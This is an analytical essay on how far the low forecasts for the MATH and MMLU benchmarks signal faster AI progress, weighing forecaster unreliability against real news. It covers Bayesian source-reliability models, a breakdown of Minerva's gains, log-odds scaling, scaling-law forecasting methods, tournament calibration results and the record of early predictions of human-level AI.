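The Hypermind crowd's forecasts were far too low on both MMLU and MATH. Whether two misses are stronger evidence of fast progress than one depends on why the crowd missed.

*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, by Bovens and Hartmann, studies how much scientists can learn from an instrument that may not work. In its model, a reliable instrument always reports correctly, while an unreliable one gives positive reports at random. Suppose a hypothesis starts at a probability of 1/2, and an effect it predicts has a 3/4 chance of occurring if the hypothesis is true and a 1/4 chance if it is false. Suppose also that the instrument has a 1/2 chance of being reliable, and that an unreliable instrument gives a positive report half the time. A report that the effect occurred then raises the hypothesis's probability to 5/8, whereas the same report from an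 instrument known to be reliable would raise it to 3/4.

They also show that a second positive report from the same instrument, about a different predicted effect, can lower the probability of the hypothesis. This happens when the instrument was already suspect and an unreliable one would nearly always give a positive report. Two positives in a row then suggest that the instrument gives positives regardless of the truth, so the first report also loses its value as evidence.

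Forecasting misses can behave in the same way. In the earlier case, poor forecasters have a 0.20 chance of a large miss in either world. The first miss raises the reader's belief in the fast world from 0.30 to 0.33, and an identical miss on a second benchmark lowers it back to 0.30. This happens because the reader is by then almost certain that the forecasters are poor, and poor forecasters are equally likely to miss in both worlds.

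With the original numbers, the second miss raises the probability of fast progress from 0.49 to 0.64. But the two misses together have a likelihood ratio of only 4.1, compared with 4 × 4 = 16 if the forecasters were known to be good. Even 4.1 is too high for MATH and MMLU, because the calculation ignores that the two scores tend to rise together.

The forecasters' record on other questions is a better way to judge them. Bovens and Hartmann compare this kind of check to testing an archaeological dating technique on objects with the date carved into them. If a good record raised the reader's initial trust from 0.7 to 0.95, the likelihood ratio for a single miss would rise from 2.2 to 3.0. The other questions need to be similar enough to the ones about AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts overall but did worse on AI.

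Distrust can also be reversed. Madsen and colleagues compared people's judgements of sources with a later version of Bovens and Hartmann's model, which sometimes predicts that trust will fall and then recover. Suppose someone makes a claim that you think has a 10% chance of being true. You also think there is a 50% chance that she is reliable, and that otherwise she would make such a claim half the time, whether or not it was true. Your trust in her should fall from 50% to 17%. It should recover to 33% if a second, independent source makes the same claim, and to 50% if a third does. A forecaster who predicted 50% on MATH for 2022 might have lost credibility at first and regained it as other evidence of fast progress came in. The recovery would be weaker if all the sources relied on the same information.

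### Timelines that depend on the forecasters

The calculations so far assume that the reader's belief about the pace of AI is independent of her opinion of the forecasters. Bovens and Hartmann criticise the usual Bayesian treatments of the Duhem–Quine problem for making the same kind of assumption. A hypothesis and the assumptions used to test it are often connected, and both may "come out of the same deceitful family".

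Timelines can be connected to benchmark forecasts in this way. Suppose a reader leans towards long timelines because forecasters she trusts do. She gives the fast world a probability of 0.20 if those forecasters are good and 0.53 if they are poor. She is 70% confident that they are good, so her overall probability for the fast world is 0.30, the same as before.

To isolate the effect of this connection, suppose the miss has the same chance in both worlds, 1% if the forecasters are good and 10% if they are poor. A reader whose timeline was independent of the forecasters should stay at 0.30. The dependent reader's belief that they are poor rises from 0.30 to 0.81, so her belief in the fast world becomes

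0.19 × 0.20 + 0.81 × 0.53 ≈ 0.47.

Her timeline has become shorter purely because the forecasters turned out to be unreliable, so for her "AI may arrive sooner than I thought" and "the forecasters did badly" are compatible conclusions. If she instead uses the four chances from the original example, which make the miss direct evidence of fast progress as well, her belief in the fast world rises to 0.67, while the independent reader's rises only to 0.49.

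A reader can be dependent in this sense without having read any forecasts, if she used the same reasoning as the forecasters. She may have expected transformative AI to take many decades because scores on hard reasoning problems were improving slowly and bigger models were only a little better than smaller ones. If that reasoning misled the forecasters on MATH, it may have misled her too. Someone whose timeline rests on the history of other technologies has no particular reason to change it because a group of forecasters misjudged a test, but she should still ask whether the score itself was more likely on one view than on the other.

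Dependence can also have the opposite effect. Another reader might expect fast progress mainly because the forecasters predicted that it would speed up. She gives the fast world 0.40 if the forecasters are good and 0.07 if they are poor, again 0.30 overall. With the miss equally likely in both worlds, her belief falls to 0.13. The two dependent readers began with the same belief in fast progress and the same trust in the forecasters, but their beliefs diverged after the same news. Jaynes (2003), in *Converging and diverging views*, argues that such disagreement need not be irrational, because people differ in what they already believe, including how far they trust the source of the news.

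For MATH, though, the second reader's reaction would be hard to defend, because she would be treating the forecasters as merely unreliable when they had expected too little progress. If she relied on them because they predicted rapid progress, the natural correction is to expect even faster progress.

### Whose surprise counts

Steinhardt gave a talk in 2022 titled *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* The answer depends on whose expectations the result is compared with. Under Bayes' rule, views about timelines should be judged by how probable the result was under each of them, and the crowd's probability does not enter the calculation.

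Suppose the crowd gave only a 1% chance to a score of 50% or more, while a reader with her own understanding of AI thinks the chance was 12% in the fast world and 8% in the slow one. If the score reaches 50%, her likelihood ratio is 1.5, so her belief in the fast world should rise from 0.30 to 0.39. Unless she had some reason to defer to the crowd, their 1% doesn't affect this calculation, and she would be wrong to update as though she had made their mistake and been equally surprised.

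The June 2023 results show how much this can vary from person to person. Steinhardt reports in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that his forecast for MATH came close and that the MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile of his forecast, so he had little reason to revise his overall expectations. But someone who still believed the Hypermind crowd's 2021 forecast for MATH had just seen it fail badly.

Even so, a result that someone expected can strongly favour one view over the other. Suppose someone is already 90% confident in the fast world and thinks a given score has a 50% chance there and a 5% chance in the slow world. Overall, she gives the score a 45.5% chance. If it occurs, the likelihood ratio is 10 in favour of the fast world, but her confidence rises only from 90% to 99% because it was already high. Someone who started at 30% and agreed about both chances would move to 81%.

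Few people write down such chances before a result arrives, and hindsight may make the result seem more likely than it did at the time. If hindsight inflates both chances by the same factor, their ratio doesn't change. But hindsight does distort the ratio if people with short timelines remember expecting the score and people with long timelines remember thinking that nobody could have expected it.

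The rule can also be run in reverse, to infer from a change in someone's probability how strong they took the evidence to be. *Queer uses for probability theory*, the chapter of Jaynes's book that contains the telepathy example, begins with a similar idea, the statistician I. J. Good's proposal to use probability theory backwards to measure how strongly a person believes something. In 2026 Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the probability of AI research and development being fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. That takes the odds from 0.18 to about 0.43, so the evidence must have seemed roughly 2.4 times as likely if full automation was coming by then as if it was not. The piece describes these guesses as "pretty reflectively unstable".

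## How much of the surprise was foreseeable

One way to divide a miss between bad forecasting and real news is to ask what a competent forecaster would have predicted from the information available at the time. Call that score *m*. The crowd's miss on MATH in June 2022 then splits into two parts:

50.3 − 12.7 = (50.3 − *m*) + (*m* − 12.7).

The first bracket is new information about the pace of AI, because even a competent forecaster would not have expected those points. The second is the crowd's forecasting error. If *m* was 25%, about 25 of the 37.6 points were new information and 12 were forecasting error.

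Anyone who picks the competent method now already knows the answer. If they try enough methods, one will give a forecast near 50% and make the crowd look careless. It helps to consider only methods that people were already using. Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), for instance, used the scores of eight models of different sizes to project how larger ones would do, so extending a curve was a known technique a year before the Hypermind contest. It also helps to rank methods by how well they predict data that wasn't used to fit them, as the research group Epoch AI does with rival trend curves in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. But someone still has to decide which methods to compare, so hindsight always has some influence.

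### Pay, effort and the software

The forecasters may have been wrong because they were paid only about $20 per forecast, or because Hypermind limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Steinhardt had another forecast to check both explanations against. He paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI, around $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, using a different tool that let them draw any distribution. Minerva's 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, so they gave only about a one-in-four chance to a score that high in 2026, four years after Minerva reached it. They would presumably have thought it far less likely for 2022.

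The Hypermind crowd was badly paid, but Samotsvety's better-paid forecasters expected slower progress. Samotsvety's median for 2026 must have been below 50.3%, whereas the Hypermind crowd's central forecast for 2025 was 52%. This is only one comparison, so the difference could be chance, but it makes low pay a poor explanation for the miss.

Lifland's own forecast is a second check. The software's width limit constrained him on MMLU, but he didn't use all the width it allowed on MATH, so the limit can't have caused his miss there.

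Steinhardt later conceded that the Hypermind forecasters "seemed not super good at AI questions", or weren't trying hard enough. But forecasters he rated highly were also surprised. All of these people were working from much the same public evidence, so they could all have made the same mistake.

### What the scores of 2021 supported

Hypermind also plotted the current record next to the question. One participant, commenting on *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, guessed that this led ignorant forecasters to predict values too close to the record. The small gains that the crowd expected on MATH and MMLU fit that guess, but its overestimate of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 does not. Records can only rise, so staying too close to the current one would have made that forecast too low as well.

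The evidence itself also pointed to a low number. Hendrycks and colleagues had published seven results on MATH, all from versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The four GPT-2 models make the cleanest series, because all of them had trained on the same mathematics exercises. Their scores rose from 5.4% at 0.1 billion parameters to 6.9% at 1.5 billion, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. Minerva had 540 billion parameters, and extending the series to that size gives

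6.9 + 1.3 × log₁₀(540 / 1.5) ≈ 10%.

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reports that PaLM, which had the same number of parameters as Minerva, scored 8.8% on MATH before the further training that made it Minerva. The trend was therefore about right for size alone. A forecaster who followed it would have given a lower median than the crowd, and if *m* was 10%, none of the miss was foreseeable.

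The history of other benchmarks suggests a much higher *m*. On LAMBADA, which asks a model for the last word of a passage, the record went from 7.3% in the paper that introduced the test to 49% within a year. In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt looked at a plot of benchmark records over time from the 2021 Dynabench paper and noticed that new benchmarks often see "immediate huge gains" followed by slower ones. A forecaster who relied on this pattern in 2021 could have defended a median of 30% or 40%, in which case most of the miss was error.

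Hindsight is a serious problem when judging what was foreseeable. A reader of Steinhardt's results brought up LAMBADA only after Minerva had appeared, and LAMBADA matches MATH suspiciously well. The same reader thought forecasters in 2021 should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance, but admitted judging this after the fact.

Still, if one sensible method points to 10% and another to 40%, a forecaster should spread her probability widely. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the crowd instead considered any score above 20% extremely unlikely. That was overconfident given only seven results from two model families, and it is the clearest mistake in the 2021 forecast. The case against the median of 12.7% is much weaker.

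### Where Minerva's points came from

The results that Lewkowycz and colleagues published make it possible to take the 43.4-point rise apart.

| System | Score on MATH | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with mathematics exercises (the 2021 record) | 6.9% | |
| PaLM | 8.8% | +1.9 |
| Minerva (PaLM with further mathematical training), one attempt per problem | 33.6% | +24.8 |
| Minerva, majority vote over 64 attempts | 50.3% | +16.7 |

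Step-by-step reasoning has no separate row because both PaLM and Minerva used it. The reasoning alone clearly did little for PaLM. It may have helped more once the model was trained on a lot of mathematics, but these figures can't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the training.

The largest gain came from the training text. Google's researchers gathered 38.5 billion tokens from scientific papers and from web pages containing formulas, and they preserved the formulas, which earlier collections of web text had often lost. People could have seen in 2021 that this kind of training was worth trying. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that a small model trained on mathematics exercises could match one 130 times its size, but limits on OpenAI's interface kept them from training GPT-3 the same way. Nobody had yet published the obvious next experiment, which was to train a very large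 model on a great deal of mathematics.

The size of the gain was much harder to foresee. Based on the trend in the GPT-2 scores, making a model 130 times larger would add less than three points (1.3 × log₁₀ 130 ≈ 2.7), whereas the mathematical training added almost 25.

Majority voting was even harder to anticipate. Lewkowycz and colleagues took the method from a 2022 paper that came out after Hypermind closed entries. Other researchers had already tried generating many solutions and filtering them, so the general idea was known, but nobody had published how voting would affect MATH scores.

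Voting also changed what the score measured, from a model's success with one attempt to its success with 64. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence behind such forecasts, lists changes in testing methods among the reasons results from different years are hard to compare. On a single attempt, Minerva scored 33.6%, which would have cut the crowd's error from 37.6 percentage points to 20.9. But the higher score counted under the contest's rules, and a careful forecaster would have asked whether those rules allowed repeated attempts.

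Existing models could also do better than the published record, which was still 6.9% at the time. The smallest version of Minerva was about a twentieth the size of GPT-3, and it scored 14.1% with one attempt per problem and 25.4% with voting. Google's researchers also tested davinci-002, which OpenAI already offered to the public, and it scored 19.1%. A laboratory that put enough work into mathematics could therefore have beaten the crowd's forecast without building a bigger model than those of 2020.

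This makes the jump look partly like a backlog of gains that researchers could have made earlier but made all at once. The jump is still informative about AI, since few people knew that so much ability was within reach of existing models. But it is weaker evidence that scores would keep rising at the same speed.

### Percentage points and log-odds

In percentage points, the actual gain on MATH was 7.5 times the expected one. That comparison treats every point as equally hard to gain, which is probably wrong near the bottom of the scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many benchmarks on one scale of capability, uses the formula

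score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the score responds to the gap between them. If capability grows steadily, the score follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near 0%, fastest around 50% and slowly again near 100%. A forecaster who extends a straight line from the bottom of the curve will predict scores that are far too low.

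Converting each score *p* to its log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), straightens the curve, so that equal gains in capability become equal steps.

| | Score on MATH | Log-odds | Gain over the 2021 record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record in 2021 | 6.9% | −2.60 | |
| Forecast for June 2022 | 12.7% | −1.93 | 0.67 |
| Result | 50.3% | 0.01 | 2.61 |

On this scale, the actual gain was 3.9 times the expected gain. In ordinary odds, the crowd expected the odds of a correct answer to roughly double, and they rose almost fourteenfold. The better scale removes about half of the apparent mismatch, but the forecast was still badly wrong.

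Switching to log-odds makes little difference for MMLU, because its scores were nearer the middle of the curve. After an adjustment for the 25% that guessing earns, the expected gain was 0.18 in log-odds and the actual gain was 0.74. The actual gain was a little over four times the expected gain, and the ratio is similar in points. So the crowd expected about a quarter of the actual progress on each benchmark, and MATH looked so much worse mainly because its scores started close to zero.

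The crowd's longer forecasts also look different in log-odds, where they rise at close to a constant pace. As percentages, the forecasts of 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52% seem to accelerate, but a steady gain of 0.67 a year in log-odds from 6.9% would give 12.7%, 22%, 36% and 52%.

In the year after Minerva, the record rose from 50.3% to 69.6%, a gain of 0.82 in log-odds. That was only slightly faster than the forecasters had predicted and less than a third of the previous year's gain. Someone who expected the 2022 pace to continue would have predicted 93% for June 2023. One more year on one benchmark isn't conclusive, but the slowdown is what we should expect if much of the 2022 jump came from a backlog.

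### The forecasts for June 2023

After the first results, Steinhardt and his research group spent an hour making their own forecasts for MATH and MMLU. He published the numbers and his reasoning in July 2022, so his method can't be dismissed as hindsight.

For MATH, he began with the past trend. He calculated that the record had risen about 2.9 points a month since March 2021 and would reach 85% after another year at that pace. Because benchmarks tend to slow down after a big first jump, he assumed 60% of that pace, which gave 71%. He then listed the improvements that researchers might make to Minerva and, assuming that some large organisation made the effort, again estimated about 71%. Based on how often laboratories had published such papers, he saw roughly a 12% chance that nobody would make significant progress. He raised his final median to 73%, partly because the Metaculus community's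 forecast was 74%.

The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Jacob Steinhardt's forecast distribution. The MMLU result fell at the 66th, with GPT-4 scoring 86.4% against his median of 82%. Metaculus had similar forecasts, which Steinhardt judges slightly better than his own in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*.

Hypermind's forecasters had a median forecast of 64.1% for MATH, and the result fell within their range. Their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, and the result was far outside their distribution.

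That MMLU forecast is the best example of a foreseeable error, because a few lines of arithmetic would have exposed it. Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, but Minerva had beaten it by 75.0% to 54.9% on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the 57. A single model as good as Chinchilla on the rest and as good as Minerva on these would score

67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2%.

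So the crowd's median forecast for the following summer, 72.5%, was below the 74.2% that two published models could already reach between them. The forecast was still coherent, because a laboratory would have to train one model with both strengths, and Steinhardt put the chance of that at only about 65%. But the forecasters thought the record would more likely than not stay below 74.2% for another year, and that figure assumed no better methods or larger models. Steinhardt called the median too low in his July post. Hypermind's forecasters had until 14 August to respond, and by October a Google model, Flan-PaLM, had scored 75.2%.

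The mistake may have come partly from neglect. One participant wondered whether Hypermind's figure still included forecasts from 2021 that nobody had updated.

Steinhardt also reviewed his reasons for the MATH forecast to see whether he had been right by luck. The 69.6% score came from a version of GPT-4 that researchers had trained further on mathematics. His breakdown of the gain is a guess, because OpenAI published few details about GPT-4.

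| Source of improvement | What he expected in 2022 (points) | His estimate in 2023 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Better balance between model size and training data | 4, if it happened | 4 |
| Larger model | About 2, if it happened | 5 |
| More general training data | Overlooked | 2 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| More mathematical training data | About 5 | −1 |
| A better way than voting to choose among answers | 8, possibly 25 | 0 |

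His estimates add up to 18 points, close to the actual gain of 19.3, but several of the individual estimates were wrong. He had expected 13 points from two sources that together contributed −1. GPT-4's developers used less specialised mathematical text than Google had used for Minerva, a possibility he had not considered. Researchers did develop a better way of choosing among answers, worth about 10 points, but it broke the contest's rules because they had trained it on forbidden data. If it had counted, the result would have been around 80%, still inside his 80% interval.

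The researchers had the model write solutions to practice problems, then trained it on the ones that reached the right answer. They did this only to make its solutions easier to split into steps, but Steinhardt inferred from similar work that it had also raised the score. He had mostly imagined that reasoning would improve through cleverer prompts, but the improvement did not come from them.

Because there are many ways to raise a score, a forecaster can predict the total well without knowing which ones researchers will use. The 2021 forecasts can therefore be fairly criticized for not leaving room for methods nobody had thought of yet, even though nobody could reasonably have been expected to predict majority voting in particular.

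However, it would be unfair to expect the crowd of 2021 to have matched Steinhardt's accuracy. By July 2022 he could examine a strong model with published scores at three sizes and an analysis of its mistakes, while the earlier forecasters had only a handful of results between 3% and 7%. He also made only two forecasts, on related benchmarks, so his success is limited evidence of skill.

### How far formulas reach

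Researchers have since tried to turn this kind of prediction into a formula. Owen (2024) fitted S-shaped curves to the scores of public language models as a function of the computation used to train them. One difficulty is that some developers get much better performance than others from the same amount of computation.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) measure capability from scores on standard benchmarks. Across 77 models, a single factor, roughly a weighted average of all the scores, explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three factors explained about 97%. Within each family of models, the main factor rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation. They could then predict how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent, using only data from models weaker than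 GPT-3.5.

They also predicted how much large models would gain from step-by-step reasoning and majority voting, using results from small ones. Minerva's scores show why this can work. Voting added 11.3 points to the smallest version, 15.8 to the middle one and 16.7 to the largest, so anyone who had seen the first two numbers could have roughly guessed the third. But in 2021 nobody had published even the first. Such formulas can estimate how much a technique will help, but only after somebody has tried it.

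They also become unreliable when extended far beyond the models they were fitted to. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports average errors below three points for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation as any used in the fit. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), forecasts were useful only when results were available from models trained with at least about 1/100 as much computation as the target. The largest model in the GPT-2 series had 1/360 as many parameters as Minerva, and the gap in computation was probably wider, because larger models usually train on more text. The trend came so close to PaLM's score partly by luck.

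A curve's close fit to past data does little to ensure a good forecast. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which most curves fitted to such data failed to extrapolate reliably. In its own example, which used a common-sense test called HellaSwag, all the curves closely fitted the early part of a training run. When the researchers extended them to a point 18 times further on, the curve based on the model's general skill at predicting text was off by about nine points, while a curve based on a measure chosen for that test was off by 0.3.

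Very low scores are a further problem because they can be too noisy to fit. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* discarded results less than five points above guessing for this reason. The 2021 MATH scores were barely above that threshold. Modern methods applied to the same data would therefore have justified a very wide forecast. This supports the complaint that the crowd's forecast was too narrow, but it doesn't give a better median.

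Most of these studies predict the score of a particular model whose training computation is known. Someone forecasting a record also has to guess which models will exist by the deadline and what their developers will do with them. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) addresses part of this problem by estimating the best score developers can reach with a given amount of training computation, then testing the estimate on later generations of models.

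In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) went further and predicted record scores from release dates. They compared six methods on 38 models, fitting each method to older models and testing it on newer ones. The best method used release dates to predict general capability, and general capability to predict scores. Its typical error was about eight points, compared with about twelve for curves that predicted scores directly from training computation.

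They then used a closely related method, with a typical error of 9.5 points, to forecast scores on three benchmarks for January 2026. With the best available tools around the models, they expected 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and 66% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises. For RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research and sets the level of human experts at 1, they had no results from specially tuned systems and forecast 0.73. The scores at the end of 2025 were 80.9%, 82% and 1.13, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The method was six points too high on SWE-bench Verified and sixteen too low on Cybench, much like the human forecasters surveyed. On RE-Bench it missed most of the progress, while the human forecasters were nearly exact.

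Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out the gains from letting models compute for longer before answering, a recent development with little data to fit. When Epoch AI compared trend curves on four measures of capability, three showed strong evidence of a speed-up, apparently due to the new reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Extending the slower trend from before those models would have given forecasts that were too low.

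## Overconfidence, bias and the forecasts that ran too fast

The best-known errors in forecasting AI benchmarks were underestimates. Whether they justify moving every AI forecast earlier depends on what was wrong with the forecasts. People often call a forecaster with several bad misses "miscalibrated", but the word covers both overconfidence and bias, which have different remedies.

An overconfident forecaster makes her intervals too narrow, so results fall outside them too often on both sides. A forecaster with a directional bias centres her intervals too low or too high, so results keep landing on the same side. Suppose someone's timeline is a bell curve with a median of 2050. She then learns either that her intervals are usually half as wide as they should be, or that her dates are usually ten years too late.

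| Timeline | Median | 80% interval | Chance of arrival before 2035 | Chance of arrival after 2065 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2050 | 2040–2060 | 3% | 3% |
| Twice as wide | 2050 | 2030–2070 | 17% | 17% |
| Ten years earlier | 2040 | 2030–2050 | 26% | Under 0.1% |

Widening the curve doesn't change the median, but it makes arrival before 2035 and arrival after 2065 each about six times as likely. The ten-year shift, by contrast, almost rules out arrival after 2065. So a reader who thinks forecasters are merely overconfident still has a reason to take both early and late arrival more seriously.

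To tell the faults apart, we can find the percentile at which each result fell in its forecast, then count the results in each band. Here are invented counts for three forecasters with 20 results each:

| Percentile of the result | Calibrated | Overconfident | Biased low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 20–40 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 40–60 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 60–80 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 80–100 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

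A calibrated forecaster's results spread evenly over the bands, apart from luck. If the forecaster is overconfident, the results pile up at both ends, and if the forecaster is biased, they pile up at one. A forecaster can be both overconfident and biased.

The four Hypermind results of June 2022 are too few for a chart like this to distinguish bias from overconfidence. Two were above the crowd's 95th percentile and none was below the 5th, which could reflect bias or overconfidence alone. If the crowd had been overconfident but unbiased, two independent misses would still have fallen on the same side half the time.

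### How many surprises there were

If a forecaster is calibrated and two results are independent, the chance that both land above her 95th percentile is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400. If one breakthrough drives both results, so that one exceeds her 95th percentile only when the other does, the chance is 0.05, or 1 in 20. Two such misses can therefore be strong evidence of poor forecasting or fairly ordinary, depending on how closely the results are linked.

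Most real cases lie in between. Let *q* be the chance of a surprise on MMLU given that there was one on MATH. The chance of both is then 0.05 × *q*. If *q* is 0.4, for instance, the chance is 0.02. We can turn this into a number of separate surprises by asking what power of 0.05 gives the same figure:

0.05<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.02, so *n* ≈ 1.3.

On that assumption, the two misses are worth about 1.3 independent ones.

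The two misses had partly different causes. Most of Minerva's gain on MATH came from mathematical text and majority voting, and Chinchilla set the MMLU record without either. But both forecasts depended on an estimate of how much money and effort laboratories would put into large language models, and an estimate that was too low would have made both forecasts too low. The misses on MATH and MMLU therefore probably count as more than one surprise but less than two independent ones.

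The 2022 persuasion tournament adds less evidence than it seems to, because MATH and MMLU were two of its three benchmarks. Its question about the International Mathematical Olympiad is more of a separate test. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, three years after Minerva, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%. But this question is also about mathematics, so anyone who underestimated AI's mathematical ability in 2022 would tend to get it wrong too.

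### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money and deadlines ranging from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) worked out where each answer fell in the community's final forecast, reversing the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress.

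Taken together, the 69 answers showed no evidence of bias. The picture changed when Prieto separated them by subject:

| Subject | Example | Forecasts of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Record scores | Too low |
| Computing power | Best chip performance per dollar | Too high |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a subfield | Too high |
| Economics | Market value of technology companies | Slightly too high, but consistent with no bias |

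So the balanced total came from errors in opposite directions. If the Metaculus community had just been sceptical about AI, its forecasts should have been too low on most subjects. Perhaps AI improved surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects elsewhere lagged. Prieto raises this explanation but has doubts, because some of the other questions had little to do with AI. One concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. Counts of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Without those questions, the evidence that the other forecasts were too high is much weaker.

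The Metaculus forecasts also show signs of overconfidence. When a calibrated forecaster's result is below her median, it should be below her 10th percentile only one time in five. When the Metaculus forecasts were too bullish, the result was below the 10th percentile more than half the time.

That can be consistent with an even spread over all 69 answers, because the test Prieto used for evenness can miss sizeable departures from it. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the share of answers expected below some percentile and the share observed there. With 69 answers, it detects unevenness only if the gap exceeds about 1.36/√69, or 0.16. As many as 26% of the answers could therefore have fallen below the 10th percentile without the test detecting it.

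The forecasts were also poor by the site's standards. Prieto used a logarithmic score, which is higher when a forecast gives the actual result a higher probability, and zero when it spreads probability evenly over the whole range. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions with numerical answers, and about 30% of the forecasts did no better than an even spread. Top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts who answered an earlier set of AI questions averaged 1.77 on the numerical ones. They showed no bias, and may have been underconfident on the yes-or-no questions. Only 34 of the earlier questions had been resolved, and the two sets contained different questions, so the comparison is weak evidence about what kind of forecaster does best.

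### Hydrogen, carbon capture and simple baselines

The persuasion tournament's forecasters expected much faster progress than occurred in two climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the domain experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median was 320,000 tonnes, about 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 600,000, about 60 times.

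The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both AI and these technologies, which made them look better on AI and worse on climate. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to be optimistic about it. If so, the experts did better on AI partly because AI moved fast. Two climate questions can't establish this, but they are a reason not to treat the AI results as proof of insight.

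The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and a trend baseline that extends the recent trend. Individual participants did not beat either. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend baseline.

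This result both supports and complicates the poor-forecasting reading. Well-paid people who spent months on their forecasts did little better than simple rules such as extending a trend line, so it isn't surprising that they also got AI wrong. But the rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. On MATH, predicting no change or extending the trend in the GPT-2 scores would have been even further off than the crowd's forecast.

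### Early predictions of human-level AI

Older predictions about AI, by contrast, have a reputation for expecting progress too soon. The usual example is from Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, who predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. People often date this prediction to 1965, when it appeared in a book. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many such predictions to their sources for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960.

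In context, Simon's claim was less sweeping than the quotation suggests. He expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some manual work, some loosely structured problem-solving and services that depend on meeting face to face. Other predictions of his are harder to defend. In 1957 he said a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

Like Simon, the mathematician I. J. Good predicted progress too early. He guessed in 1962 that a machine would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. But Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate how much hype there was at the time. The most extravagant quotation comes from *Life* magazine, which reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years.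 Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained other plain errors.

A 1972 survey gives a better idea of what ordinary researchers thought. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence in machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. About three in five gave dates that had passed by the end of 2022. The typical respondent was too optimistic, though far less so than the famous quotations suggest.

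Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to study AI predictions systematically. From a database going back to 1950, they took 95 that gave a date for human-level AI and reduced each to a single year. Dates 15 to 25 years ahead were the most common. If people in 1965 and 2005 both put AI about twenty years away, their predictions can't owe much to what they knew about the state of the field. The predictions also often differed from one another by fifty years.

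Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, but they used it to identify experts. They therefore counted some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, as both experts and non-experts.

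When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, they still clustered, but less strongly, with 36% falling 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% among researchers aiming at general AI and 27% among other AI researchers, although he called the data "incredibly sparse".

These records are biased toward predictions that were too early. A prediction of human-level AI fails if its date passes without such AI, but one that is decades too late can't fail until the AI arrives. All 15 of the failed predictions that Armstrong and Sotala examined were therefore bound to be too early, whatever the forecasters' general tendency. The choice of forecasters adds to the bias. According to Muehlhauser, about 70% of the individual forecasts in a similar collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people interviewed by one person in 2011 and 2012. Armstrong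 and Sotala also reduced any collection of expert opinions to its median, so a survey of dozens of scientists counted no more than one enthusiast's prediction.

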